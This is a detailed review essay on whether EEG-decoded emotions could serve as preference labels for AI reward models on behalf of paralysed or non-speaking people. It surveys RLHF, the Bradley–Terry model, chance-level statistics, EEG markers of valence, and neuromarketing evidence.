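# EEG emotion signals as preference labels for people who cannot speak

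## What would it mean to use brain signals as preference labels?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A decoder is a trained model that estimates a mental state from EEG, such as how pleasant a person finds what they are hearing. A preference label records that a person prefers one option to another, or accepts or rejects one, and AI systems learn much of what people want from large collections of these labels. Some people are conscious but cannot speak, write or point, so they cannot supply labels in the usual way. A system might instead estimate their feelings from EEG and use the estimate in place of a choice or rating.

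Suppose a system plays a paralysed man two pieces of music, a loud rock track and a slow piano piece, and has to learn which one to put on tomorrow. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar real case. The man had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement, and he had lost reliable control even of his eyes. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his motor cortex, and he learned to raise or lower the firing rate of nerve cells there to answer yes or no as a synthesised voice read out letters. On day 245 after the operation, he spelled that he would like to hear an album by the band Tool, loud. He averaged about one character a minute, so a request of that length would take roughly half an hour.

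EEG is recorded from the scalp without surgery, and the man would not have to spell out how he feels. If a system could tell from the recording that he enjoyed one track more than the other, it could learn his taste while he listened.

### How a system learns from choices

The standard method for learning from preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps for language models. First, developers train a model that can follow requests. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which scores how much people would like an output. Third, they adjust the first model so that its outputs score well. A music player needs a simpler system with corresponding parts: some tracks, a record of which of two tracks the listener picked, and a score for each track.

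The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the picks. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of tracks A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two tracks with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring track's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Each pick adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen track already scores two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In the second case, training raises the chosen track's score relative to the other's.

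Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them changes no probability. This helps an EEG system slightly. If a decoder makes the man look too cheerful by the same amount all afternoon, it still ranks the two tracks correctly. But he can't hear both tracks at once, and an error that arises between one and the next, for example because an electrode is drying out, can make the ranking wrong.

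The formula also allows for labelling mistakes, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats it as a model of a noisy or unreliable human. Under the formula, the labeller makes many mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value and few when they are far apart. A decoder's errors need not follow that pattern. For example, if the man tenses his jaw at the tracks he loves, the decoder might fail on exactly those tracks.

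Once the reward model is trained, the system uses its scores instead of the listener's responses, and picks or generates whatever scores highest. The *Survey* describes the learned score as a surrogate for the true reward and warns that training an agent on a score fitted to comparisons can produce poor behaviour. A slightly wrong score does little damage when the system chooses between two tracks, but a system that searches millions of tracks or composes music on request is much more likely to end up with music that scores higher than it should.

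### What a scalp recording gives

EEG follows brain activity almost as it happens but locates it poorly, as Voity, Lopez and colleagues (2024) note in *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome*. Each electrode yields one channel, a voltage that equipment samples hundreds of times a second. Laboratory caps have 32 to 128 channels and consumer headsets often have 4 to 14, so a low-channel recording covers only a handful of places on the head. Having fewer electrodes reduces detail and also makes it harder for software to rebuild a bad channel from the others. With only four electrodes, it has very little data to use. Mari, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, recorded 129 channels and could rebuild bad ones, but they still discarded about a quarter of their trials.

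To train a decoder, researchers need stretches of EEG whose correct label they already know. They fit the decoder on some of them, test it on the rest, and repeat with different splits. *Exceeding chance level by chance* (Combrisson and Jerbi, 2015) describes this method, called cross-validation, as the standard procedure. The decoder's accuracy is the share of test stretches it labels correctly.

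The study by Mari and colleagues shows how much a decoder's measured accuracy depends on which recordings researchers hold out for testing. Sixty-two volunteers looked at photographs of faces and everyday scenes, half of them showing pain, and reported after each whether pain was present. In cross-validation, the decoders separated pain from neutral with 67% accuracy for faces and 61% for scenes. When 27 of the volunteers returned at least six weeks later, the same decoders did no better than chance on the new recordings. The accuracy of a decoder that only had to tell faces from scenes also fell, from 78% to 66%, but stayed above chance, so the type of picture was easier to decode than whether it showed someone in pain.

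The researchers in that experiment already knew the labels, which described the photographs, but nobody knows beforehand which track the paralysed man likes. Calibration, the fitting of a decoder to one person, normally uses that person's own reports as labels, and those are missing here. The alternative is to play him music that most people find pleasant or unpleasant and assume that he agrees with them.

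"Better than chance" also needs some care. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time in the long run, but over a short run it can look a good deal better. Combrisson and Jerbi use the binomial distribution. With n trials and c equally likely classes, the probability that a guesser gets at least z right is

$$P(z) = \sum_{i=z}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^i \left(\frac{c-1}{c}\right)^{n-i}$$

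For two classes, this gives the accuracy that a decoder has to exceed before guessing becomes an implausible explanation:

| Trials | Accuracy to exceed (p < 0.05) | Accuracy to exceed (p < 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 85% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 58% | 65% |
| 200 | 56% | 61% |

Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues (2008) are a little stricter in *Better than random?* because they also count surprisingly bad results. They calculate that 59 right out of 100 is still compatible with guessing.

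Accuracy above the chance threshold shows that the signal carries some information about the label, but it doesn't make any single label reliable. A decoder that is right on 57% of 200 trials beats chance but still mislabels 86 of them. Trials with music also take a long time. Listening to 200 pairs of half-minute clips takes 200 minutes, and the listener may tire quickly and cannot ask for a break.

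### Reading a state or receiving an answer

A brain-computer interface translates brain activity into an output such as a letter or a command. Galiotta, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2022), in *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces for people with Disorders of Consciousness*, distinguish active from passive systems. An active interface needs the person to do something on purpose, such as imagining a movement or counting the times their own name comes up. A passive interface reads states that the person has anyway. (Some researchers add a reactive type, in which the person attends to one of several stimuli in order to select it; since that too is deliberate, it belongs with the active kind for present purposes.)

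The man who asked for Tool was using an active interface, meaning one he controlled deliberately. It failed often, with intelligible output on 44 of the 107 days on which he tried to spell. On the days it worked, Chaudhary and colleagues had his answer without needing to decode his emotions. An answer to "which of these two?" is an ordinary preference label, though a slow one. The case for passive reading is therefore strongest where deliberate control fails or takes too much effort to use for every small choice.

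*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) also makes a case for brain signals as preference labels that doesn't depend on paralysis. It proposes using passive signals as feedback for aligning language models because explicit ratings are costly to collect, come only after a complete output and don't include reasons. In its experiment, 13 people read statements word by word while wearing 64 electrodes. Decoders distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with an average accuracy of 78%, but they could not distinguish words the readers agreed with from words they disagreed with, which a preference label requires.

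*Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* notes that passive interfaces do not depend on the user being aware of what information they transmit. This spares the listener effort, but he may never know what the system has concluded about him, and without another channel he cannot correct or refuse it.

The standard terms for the direction and strength of a feeling are valence and arousal. They are the two dimensions the circumplex model uses to describe affect, the felt quality of a state. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes valence as running from pleasure to displeasure and arousal as running from alert to sleepy. If a loud rock track raises the man's arousal, he may be enjoying it or distressed by it. Low arousal during the piano piece could mean that he is content or bored. A system therefore needs valence to choose between the tracks, because a decoder that mostly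 picks up arousal would choose the louder one whether or not he liked it.

*Investigating the roles of age, sex, depression, and anxiety* distinguishes core affect, the person's own feeling, from affective quality, the potential of a stimulus to change feelings. Music that most listeners rate as cheerful has a pleasant affective quality, but it may not affect a particular listener. A decoder trained on consensus labels may therefore learn to recognise cheerful music rather than the listener's own feelings.

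### The people in question

"Cannot speak" covers several conditions, and they leave quite different evidence of what a person wants.

In the locked-in state, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, a person is fully conscious and almost completely paralysed but can typically still blink and move the eyes up and down. The condition is rare. Voity and colleagues cite a Norwegian registry that counted 51 people with complete or incomplete forms in a population of about 5.5 million. People in this state can choose between two tracks by blinking once for no and twice for yes, and they can write whole sentences with letter boards or eye trackers. *Assistive Technologies for Individuals with a Disability from a Neurological Condition* reports a comparison in which eye tracking was faster and more usable than an EEG interface for people with severe motor impairment, and took less mental effort.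 Decoded emotion therefore has little to offer as a replacement for these methods, but it could be useful to study in this group because they can say when the decoder is wrong.

A person in the completely locked-in state loses control of their eyes too. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) note in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* that this prevents even the detection of consciousness, so an observer at the bedside cannot see what the person prefers. That leaves only evidence from before the person lost the ability to communicate. ALS often reaches this point in stages, which leaves time to write down tastes and record EEG while the person can still confirm what they feel. A stroke that causes total paralysis within a day leaves no such time.

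In a disorder of consciousness, a lasting state after brain injury, it is uncertain whether the patient is aware. Galiotta and colleagues describe a range from the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no awareness, to the minimally conscious state, in which they show small and inconsistent signs of it. Bedside examinations often miss awareness. Their review reports that clinicians have misdiagnosed up to 43% of minimally conscious patients as vegetative, and between 5% and 15% of locked-in patients as well. Following a command is the strongest evidence of awareness, and some patients do so only in their brain activity. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* reports such responses in 60 of 241 patients (25%) who showed no visible response to commands. The tests do not establish whether the other three quarters are aware, because a conscious patient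 can fail them. Relatives can act as proxy reporters and say, for example, that a patient always loved the piano, but they are describing the person before the injury.

Some people who do not speak can still move a little and choose, and many of them have severe intellectual and multiple disabilities. Lancioni, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Possible assistive technology solutions for people*, describe sensors that respond to turning the head, closing the eyelids for a long time or moving one finger. Each sensor is linked to a different event, so a small movement selects that event. Behavioural researchers have run preference assessments with non-speaking people for decades. *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* uses a version in which the participant sees two of six items at a time and chooses one, until every pair has appeared twice, with left and right swapped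 the second time. The resulting 30 choices could be used in the Bradley–Terry formula without any conversion. According to *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism*, assessments of this sort identify preferences more reliably than the suggestions of parents and carers alone.

When choosing is too hard for someone, observers infer preferences from the person's reactions. *Basic Technology to Support Stimulation Access, Activity, and Correct Posture* describes how staff and research assistants picked music for participants with extensive disabilities. They played three segments of each piece at least ten times each and kept the piece only if they saw positive reactions, such as smiling or becoming alert, in at least half of the presentations. This procedure already uses emotional reactions as preference labels, with observers judging those reactions without EEG. Any EEG method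 for people who can still smile should have to outperform it.

### From the music to the reward

When the man makes an ordinary choice, such as picking Tool, it already reflects whatever he felt and whatever else he cares about, so the process can start at preference. Labeling from EEG has to start with the sound and go through every stage: stimulus, feeling, scalp signal, decoded label, preference, and reward.

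The track has to cause the feeling, so he must be awake and able to hear, and the feeling must come from the music rather than from something else, such as a sore shoulder. The feeling has to change the voltage at the electrodes. The decoder has to estimate valence from that change, and its estimates for the two tracks have to be comparable. The more pleasant track then has to be the one he would choose, although people sometimes want music that makes them sad, or enjoy a song for three minutes but not for an evening. Finally, the reward model has to generalize from a few clips to music he has not yet heard.

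Errors accumulate between decoding his enjoyment and predicting his choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would choose the track he enjoys more 80% of the time, and that the decoder correctly identifies that track 65% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the label agrees with his choice in 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of cases. Over 100 pairs, Müller-Putz and colleagues could not tell that score from guessing.

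## Which EEG signals respond to liking, disliking and error?

To choose between the two tracks, a decoder needs an EEG feature that changes with how much the man enjoys what he hears. One kind of candidate is the event-related potential, a brief voltage pattern that follows an event such as a word appearing on a screen. The other is band power, the strength of the brain's rhythms within a range of frequencies, measured over several seconds. Either kind might show whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, or only how strong it is, and strength alone can't show which track he prefers.

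Event-related potentials are also small, so researchers usually see them only after averaging, which divides random noise by the square root of the number of trials. If a response measures 5 microvolts and the background activity 20, the response is hidden in a single trial, but averaging 64 trials reduces the noise to 2.5 microvolts. A preference label has to come from one hearing of a track, or at most a handful, so a potential that is clearly established in averages can still be nearly useless for labelling.

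### Frontal alpha asymmetry

For decades, the favourite candidate for the sign of a feeling has been a difference between the left and right sides of the front of the head. It concerns alpha, the rhythm between roughly 8 and 13 cycles a second. Alpha tends to weaken where the cortex is busy, so researchers take low alpha as a mark of activity. They measure alpha power P at a matching pair of electrodes, often F3 on the left and F4 on the right, and compute

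$$\text{asymmetry} = \ln(P_{\text{right}}) - \ln(P_{\text{left}})$$

A positive score means there is more alpha power on the right, which, as *Frontal and parietal EEG alpha asymmetry* explains, indicates relatively more activity on the left. If alpha power is 6 units at the right electrode and 4 at the left, the score is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. Only the ratio matters, so the score stays the same if alpha doubles on both sides. This is useful because alpha rises whenever people close their eyes.

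The idea that left-sided brain activity reflects pleasant feeling goes back to patients with brain damage. According to *A Review on the Role of Affective Stimuli* (2022), people with damage to the left hemisphere often became fearful and pessimistic, while damage to the right could leave them euphoric. Early EEG studies therefore read left-sided activity as pleasant feeling and right-sided activity as unpleasant feeling. But anger is unpleasant and tends to go with left-sided activity, as happiness does. Both emotions push a person toward something. According to *Is love right?*, research on anger particularly strengthened the rival reading, in which left-sided activity means approach and right-sided activity means withdrawal. Sadness may also need to be divided by motivation. Kamińska, Magnuski and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of high- and low-approach motivated sadness on frontal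 alpha asymmetry*, distinguish sadness with a strong urge to move toward something from sadness with a weak one.

On the approach reading, the sign of the score reflects an urge to approach or withdraw rather than pleasure or displeasure. If the rock track makes the man furious, his score could shift the same way as if he loved it. Approach and pleasure coincide often enough that the score might still be a fair clue, and an urge toward something could even be closer to a choice than enjoyment is. This all assumes that the shift appears reliably.

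The asymmetry score often doesn't shift in response to a picture or sound alone. The *Review* covers 61 studies that measured asymmetry during an event or stimulus. Of the 18 that used only pictures or only sounds, two found that the stimulus by itself shifted the score. Most of the others found an effect only in some group of people or under some condition, such as when people with post-traumatic stress disorder saw trauma pictures. Only two of the 18 used sound, the relevant case for music, and neither found an overall effect. One played scary and soothing sounds to 18 students, and the other played shouting, crying and everyday noises to 62.

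Videos and real objects gave better but inconsistent results. The smell of vanilla produced more left-sided activity than the smell of valerian in 58 women, but 70 people who tasted ordinary drinks and diluted vinegar showed no significant difference, even though people are very likely to dislike vinegar. Thirty-three people who watched commercials for six food products had similar EEG scores for products that they ranked far apart. Results for anger also conflict, since activity shifted to the left in footballers who imagined scenes that made them angry but to the right in students who watched an anger-inducing film clip.

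Studies of lasting traits and disorders give the measure little more support. *No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders* applied 270 variants of the analysis to resting recordings from 388 people in five studies. Thirteen gave a significant result, about as many as a 5% threshold would produce if there were no real effect. In one comparison of depressed and healthy people, using the same electrode pair and reference, two datasets showed significant differences in opposite directions (p = 0.043 and p = 0.007). Because depression is a lasting condition, these results are evidence about the measure's stability more than about whether it follows enjoyment from track to track.

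The evidence on passing states isn't encouraging either. *An asymmetric inhibition model of hemispheric differences in emotional processing* notes that asymmetry does not in general correlate with current mood. FORRT's *Emotional stress regulation*, in an online atlas of replications, records a 2024 experiment by Bischoff in which stress raised cortisol, heart rate, blood pressure and self-rated stress but did not change the asymmetry score. *Resting Frontal Asymmetry and Reward Sensitivity Theory Motivational Traits* describes a meta-analysis that found the link between asymmetry and approach-related personality weaker than people usually assume. The meta-analysts speculated that the link appeared only in men whose experimenter was an attractive woman. If something like this is true, a patient's score could depend on who records the EEG.

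### The late positive potential

The late positive potential is much easier to produce. It is a slow positive wave over the centre and back of the scalp that begins roughly half a second after an emotional picture or word appears. Halkiopoulos, Gkintoni and Boutsinas (2026), in *Mapping the Digital Mind*, pooled 18 studies and found an effect of d = 0.87, meaning the responses differed by nearly one standard deviation. They estimated that the true effect did not vary between studies. They rightly advise caution about this estimate, because studies with such different equipment and tasks would not normally agree so well.

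They also pooled 14 studies of reappraisal, in which people try to reinterpret upsetting material so that it upsets them less. Reappraisal made the wave smaller (d = −0.65). This is encouraging for preference decoding because it suggests that the wave follows the person's own reaction and not just the picture's content.

The late positive potential grows for both pleasant and unpleasant things, so its size alone does not distinguish liking from disliking. In *The Study of Human Preference Based on Integrated Analysis*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) had 14 students look at pictures of hats, fruit, snacks, scarves, drinks and pets, and press a key for like, neutral or dislike. The late positive potential was larger for both liked and disliked items. To tell the two apart, Li and colleagues propose combining it with the N1, an early negative wave that was larger over the front of the head for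 preferred items. A large late positive potential would then indicate a strong feeling, and a large N1 would indicate that the feeling was liking.

The researchers themselves say the N1 reflects early visual attention, and people also attend quickly to many things they don't like, such as spiders. The study also had only 14 participants and averaged the waveforms over many pictures. Before using this scheme with music, researchers would have to show that the early response to a sound behaves the same way.

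### Reward positivity and error-related potentials

The reward positivity comes closest to distinguishing liking from disliking. About a quarter of a second after a person learns an outcome, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp is more positive if the outcome was good than if it was bad. Older papers call the same difference the feedback-related negativity and attribute it to the brain's response to bad outcomes.

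The best evidence comes from *Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing* (Paul, Angus and colleagues, 2025), in which thirteen laboratories repeated an influential 2005 experiment with 370 people. On each of 240 trials, the participant saw the chance of winning (25%, 50% or 75%), picked one of four doors, and learned whether it hid a small cash prize. At the frontal midline electrode, whether the participant won accounted for 66% of the variation in the signal that remained after the analysis set aside the other factors, an unusually large effect for this field.

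Expectation also affected the signal, though far less. The signal differed most between a win and no win when the outcome was unexpected. A leading theory predicts this, because it treats the signal as a prediction error, the difference between what a person expected and what they got. According to Paul and colleagues, earlier studies found that expectation had clearer effects when people were learning from outcomes than when they were only guessing. A music player that adapts to the man's taste resembles a learning task more than a guessing game. As its choices improve, he would come to expect good ones, and each might produce a weaker signal. A mediocre track that pleasantly surprised him could then score higher than a favourite he expected.

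Measuring the reward positivity also requires a clear moment when the outcome becomes known. The opening bars of a track might provide one, but the third minute of a piano piece does not. The signal is also much less dependable in individuals than in the group. Even after averaging each person's trials separately for wins and losses, the researchers could not find a peak in at least one of the two conditions for 108 people.

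Error-related potentials are closely related signals. When someone presses the wrong key, a negative wave called the error-related negativity appears 50 to 100 milliseconds later. Halkiopoulos and colleagues describe its main source as the anterior cingulate cortex, deep in the brain's midline, and interpret it as a sign that the brain has detected a conflict between the intended and actual actions. Someone who can't press keys doesn't make this kind of error but can still learn that something has gone wrong. The relevant signal is then the later response to feedback, which the same theory traces to the same region.

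Suppose he uses his interface to ask for Tool, and the system announces the piano piece. An error signal at that moment would be useful because it would mean that the system had misunderstood him. Researchers have used such signals as rewards for robots, whose task is usually obvious to the person watching. But an error is a mismatch with a goal. If he hasn't requested anything and the system plays something he finds dull, there may be no error signal to detect, so the absence of one doesn't show that he is enjoying the music.

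### The N400

The N400 is a negative wave over the centre and back of the scalp, 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit what the reader expects or knows. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* describes a well-known example with Dutch trains, which are yellow. Readers produced an N400 when they read that the trains were white, which is false, or sour, which is nonsense. The wave therefore indicates a mismatch but doesn't distinguish a false statement from an absurd one, and it isn't specific to unpleasant surprises.

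EEG can still pick up disagreement under the right conditions. In another experiment that the chatbot study cites, Christians read statements about whether euthanasia was acceptable or unacceptable. On average, words that clashed with their values produced a larger N400 and a larger late positive potential. But when Andreessen (2023) trained classifiers on single words from that experiment and a similar one, accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

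Proverbio and Cesati (2024), in *Neural correlates of recalled sadness, joy, and fear states*, looked for EEG signals of feelings themselves in the same time window. Their 20 healthy volunteers kept their bodies and eyes still to imitate locked-in patients. After seeing a drawing of a sad, joyful or frightened person, they tried to bring back that feeling from their own experience. The researchers estimated where in the brain the scalp voltages came from. Activity was higher in right temporal and left superior frontal areas during sadness, in the left limbic region during fear, and in the right orbitofrontal cortex during joy.

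Joy is pleasant and the other two are not, so this is some evidence that the signal reflects whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. But the volunteers deliberately summoned each feeling on cue, which is closer to using an active interface than to having a passive one detect their reactions. The researchers discarded data from 11 of the 31 people they recorded because of artifacts and technical problems, and left decoding single recollections to later work.

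### Band power and differential entropy

Music unfolds over minutes and has no single onset, so band power suits it better than any of these brief potentials. Software splits the EEG into frequency bands, from delta (about 1 to 4 cycles a second) up to gamma (above about 30), and measures the power in each band at each electrode. Emotion decoders often use a version called differential entropy. If the voltages in a band follow a bell curve with variance σ², then

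$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

The variance is the band's power, so differential entropy is half the logarithm of the power plus a constant. Doubling the power adds about 0.35 at any starting level. The alpha-band differential entropy at F4 minus that at F3 is exactly half the frontal asymmetry score, so a decoder that receives differential entropy from both electrodes already has that information.

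Band power changes for many reasons and has no built-in connection with pleasure, so a decoder needs labelled examples to learn which changes go with liking. Park, Mansour and colleagues (2026) collected such examples in *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*. Thirty people, each wearing 64 electrodes, read 50 answers from a language model for 12 seconds each and rated how satisfying they were. Gamma power over the right frontotemporal area was higher for very satisfying answers than for very dissatisfying ones during the first 4 seconds. Delta power over the frontal and temporal areas on both sides was also higher for the very satisfying answers, between 4 and 12 seconds.

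These differences are between positive and negative reactions, as rated by the readers themselves, so this is some of the most relevant evidence for preference labels. The effects were moderate, with d between 0.46 and 0.49. Here d is the average difference divided by its spread across people, so nearly a third of readers would show the opposite pattern if the differences follow a bell curve. The gamma result is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Park and colleagues describe gamma as a rhythm that accompanies negative feeling and dissatisfaction, but in their data it fell when readers were dissatisfied. Gamma also overlaps with electrical activity from the face and jaw muscles, though the researchers argue that muscle tension would have shown up on both sides of the head.

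They then trained a neural network to distinguish the two kinds of answer, and it was right 81% of the time. They used only the 796 trials with extreme ratings, out of about 1,500, so the network was not tested on moderate ratings. The test trials also came from people whose other trials were used for training. The researchers call the result a demonstration of feasibility.

### Moral words, agreement and false statements

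*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (October 2025) tested several of these potentials under harder conditions, because its decoders had to label one word at a time. The researchers chose 13 participants with similar egalitarian views so that they could predict which statements each would agree with. The participants watched 16 news clips about subjects such as racism and women's rights. After each clip, they read ten statements, and the last word of each determined its meaning. They then pressed a key to agree, disagree or say they were uncertain. In a separate task, they judged whether simple statements were true, such as one that calls a baby cat a puppy.

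For each word, the decoder received the average voltage at 64 electrodes in twelve 50-millisecond windows, from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the word appeared. That range includes the N400 and the start of the late positive potential. The researchers calibrated a separate decoder for each person on 80% of the trials and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated the analysis after using software to remove the parts of the recording that seemed to come from the eyes, muscles or other sources outside the brain.

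| What the decoder had to distinguish | Accuracy in calibration | Accuracy on held-out trials | Held-out trials, brain activity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral words | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Agreement and disagreement | 49% | 52% | 52% |
| True and false statements | 66% | 62% | 59% |

The result for moral words held up well on new trials, but the comparison with neutral words was uneven. Every moral word ended its statement and stayed on screen for 1.5 seconds, while the neutral words came from the middle of statements and stayed for about 0.8 to 1 second. The difference in display time probably matters little, because the decoder used nothing after 0.8 seconds, when every neutral word was still visible. The difference in position is a bigger problem. A cross appeared for about half a second before each moral word, which separated it from the previous word and signalled that the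 decisive word was coming. A neutral word such as "concept" followed the previous word directly. The decoder might therefore have learned to recognise the end of a statement. The researchers acknowledge the difference in position, and add that moral words carry more meaning and emotion than words like "should". At best, the decoder detected that a word mattered to the reader, which reflects the strength of the reader's reaction.

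The comparison of true and false statements was fairer, since both kinds of word came last, followed a cross and stayed on screen for the same time. Preparing to press the left key for true or the right key for false can't easily explain the result, because agreement and disagreement used the same two keys and the decoder failed to tell them apart. Still, the 62% accuracy is modest. Each person had about 30 held-out trials, so 62% means about 19 correct, and someone guessing would do at least that well roughly one time in ten. The average over 13 people is more convincing than any one person's result.

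The false statements produced a positive wave after about 500 milliseconds, rather than the N400 that earlier studies would suggest. None of the participants was a native English speaker, and the researchers suggest that people reading in a second language may not predict the end of a sentence in the same way as native speakers. If so, the same mistake can produce different waveforms depending on a person's first language, and a decoder that relied on the N400 would miss mistakes that don't produce one.

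The comparison of agreement and disagreement was as carefully matched as the one for truth, yet in calibration the decoder beat chance for only one of the 13 participants. Both researchers worked for Zander Laboratories, which develops passive brain-computer interfaces, and had no obvious reason to want this result. The average waveforms for agreement and disagreement were also hard to tell apart, so a better classifier might not have helped much. Still, agreeing with a statement is different from enjoying it. Someone who has just watched a news report about the oppression of women may completely agree with a comment condemning that oppression but feel no pleasure. The decoder's failure on agreement therefore doesn't show whether it could have distinguished statements that pleased the reader from ones that upset them.

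## How well does EEG predict what healthy people prefer?

Most of the evidence on whether EEG can predict preferences comes from neuromarketing, which uses brain recordings to study how people respond to products and advertisements. Its volunteers can show what they prefer, so researchers can check a decoder's predictions. Nobody can do this for the paralysed man. Some of these studies try to predict what one person will choose, which is the kind of prediction needed to choose music for him. Others record a few dozen people to forecast how a product will do with the public, or test whether EEG improves a forecast based on a questionnaire. Many of the field's best-known results are about the public rather than individuals.

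### Predicting one person's choice

*Using EEG to predict consumers' future choices* (Telpaz, Webb and Levy, 2015) reports an experiment that closely resembles the problem of the two tracks. People looked at products while researchers recorded their EEG, and only later chose between pairs of those products. Two measures from the midline at the front of the head predicted the choices: the N200, a negative wave about 200 milliseconds after a picture appears, and power in the theta band, roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second. The more the EEG differed between two products, the more accurate the prediction was. A music player could therefore keep a label only when the two tracks produced clearly different responses, which would give it fewer labels but make a larger share of them correct.

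Advertisements unfold over time, as music does and still pictures do not. In *Machines learn neuromarketing*, Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues (2021) showed 31 people commercials for six food products, three times each, between sketches from a comedy series. The viewers wore eight electrodes, mostly over the forehead. They then filled in a questionnaire about each product and its commercial, and chose between every pair of products six times. At the end, each viewer received the product they had picked in one randomly drawn trial, which gave them a reason to choose what they wanted. The researchers used these choices to rank the six products for each person.

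The decoder received band power from the forehead, the difference in power between the left and right sides, and inter-subject correlation, which is how closely the rises and falls in one viewer's band power match the average of everyone else watching the same commercial. From EEG alone, the best model could tell a person's favourite product from their least favourite with 66% accuracy. No model could tell the third-ranked product from the fourth.

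The 66% is a fair result for eight electrodes. Hakim and colleagues took the important precaution of putting all three of a person's viewings of a commercial in the test set together, so the decoder could not train on one viewing and then recognise another. But one product, a candy, was much more popular than the rest, with an average rank of 2.17. A decoder that recognised the candy commercial would have identified some favourites without detecting anyone's taste. Hakim and colleagues point out that the other five products had similar average ranks, which limits how much this could have helped.

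The failure on the middle ranks matters more for a music player. If the man loves Tool and can't stand pan pipes, a relative could probably say so. The system would be most useful for choices that nobody else can make for him, and many of those will be between tracks he likes about equally.

The study also found that a viewer's EEG measures changed a great deal between the first and second viewing of the same commercial. For frontal alpha power, the correlation between the two viewings was only 0.27, but it rose to 0.54 when the researchers ranked the commercials within each round of viewing. Because the order was more stable than the values themselves, a music player should compare tracks heard close together rather than on different days.

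Veillette, Heald and colleagues (2023), in *Single-trial visually evoked potentials predict both individual choice and market outcomes*, tested whether a decoder could work on items that were not in its training data. They used 129 electrodes to record EEG from 16 people who were considering 91 funding appeals from independent film projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Each participant had $15 and could offer it to a project or keep it. The decoder used the EEG from the first 0.8 seconds after the project's picture appeared, before the participant had seen any description. The researchers trained it on half the projects and tested it on the other half.

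The researchers fitted a separate decoder at each time point and scored each one by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the decoder gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" item than to a randomly chosen "no" item. Guessing gives 0.5. The highest AUC was 0.584, a little under half a second after the picture appeared. People also based their decisions on a description, so a longer recording that covered it might have done better.

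A study of faces produced higher scores. Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2022), in *Contradicted by the Brain*, showed 31 people 240 computer-generated faces at two a second while recording from 32 electrodes. Participants counted the faces they found attractive and, after each run of 60, picked them out from a display. Each face appeared six times. The decoder estimated from a single showing how often the person had picked that face, on a scale from 0 to 3. It performed better than chance for 28 of the 31 people, with an average AUC reported as 0.70 in the article's text and 0.66 in a caption.

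The task made decoding easier, which weakens what otherwise looks like the strongest evidence that EEG can provide individual labels from a single exposure. People were counting attractive faces, so every attractive face was also a target they were looking for. The brain responds to targets with a positive wave over the back half of the head, the same kind of response that spelling interfaces use to find the letter a person wants. Davis and colleagues found their clearest effect in the same place, so the decoder may have detected that a person was adding one to the count. The decoder was also tested on one showing at a time, so its training data could include other showings of the same face, which may have raised its score.

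The counting also made this experiment more like an active interface than passive EEG reading, which could be an advantage. A patient who can see and understand the instruction could count the album covers he likes, and the system would then read an answer he meant to give. This approach wouldn't help someone who can't follow the instruction. Davis and colleagues also say music would need a different method because its effects last longer and vary over time.

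Welter, Casal Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *EEG single-trial decoding of visual art preference*, removed the counting and used more natural material. Participants looked at artworks in a virtual museum and graded each one. The decoding method splits the EEG into frequency bands and, within each band, finds the weighted combinations of electrodes whose power best separates two levels of preference. It classified single viewings with accuracy significantly and substantially above chance. The researchers want to use this to choose art for visitors without interrupting them to ask for ratings.

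The best recent figure, the 81% that Park and colleagues reported for readers' satisfaction, also came only from extreme ratings. Close preferences may be hard to predict partly because people's own reports of them are inconsistent. Before their picture experiment, Li and colleagues surveyed 43 students about their product preferences. Only five could identify their preferences clearly and consistently, and another 22 could do so to a moderate degree. If a person would give a different answer an hour later, even a perfect decoder of their feelings would sometimes fail to match their rating.

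### Predicting what the public will like

Forecasting the public's behaviour from a small group's EEG is in some ways easier than predicting the choices of the people in the laboratory. Hakim and colleagues explain that a product's rank can change from one participant to the next, but its rank with the public is the same for every participant. A decoder can therefore succeed by learning how brains respond to a particular commercial, for instance because it is bright or fast, without learning how much each viewer values the product. This is a serious possibility with only six commercials.

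The best-known public forecast comes from *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies* (Boksem and Smidts, 2015), which found that EEG carried information about individual preference and commercial success that stated preferences did not. According to Live Science's *Blockbuster or Bust?*, 32 students watched 18 trailers. After each trailer they rated how much they liked the film and how much they would pay for the DVD, and at the end they ranked all 18. The more beta power (the band between alpha and gamma) a student showed during a trailer, the higher that student ranked the film.

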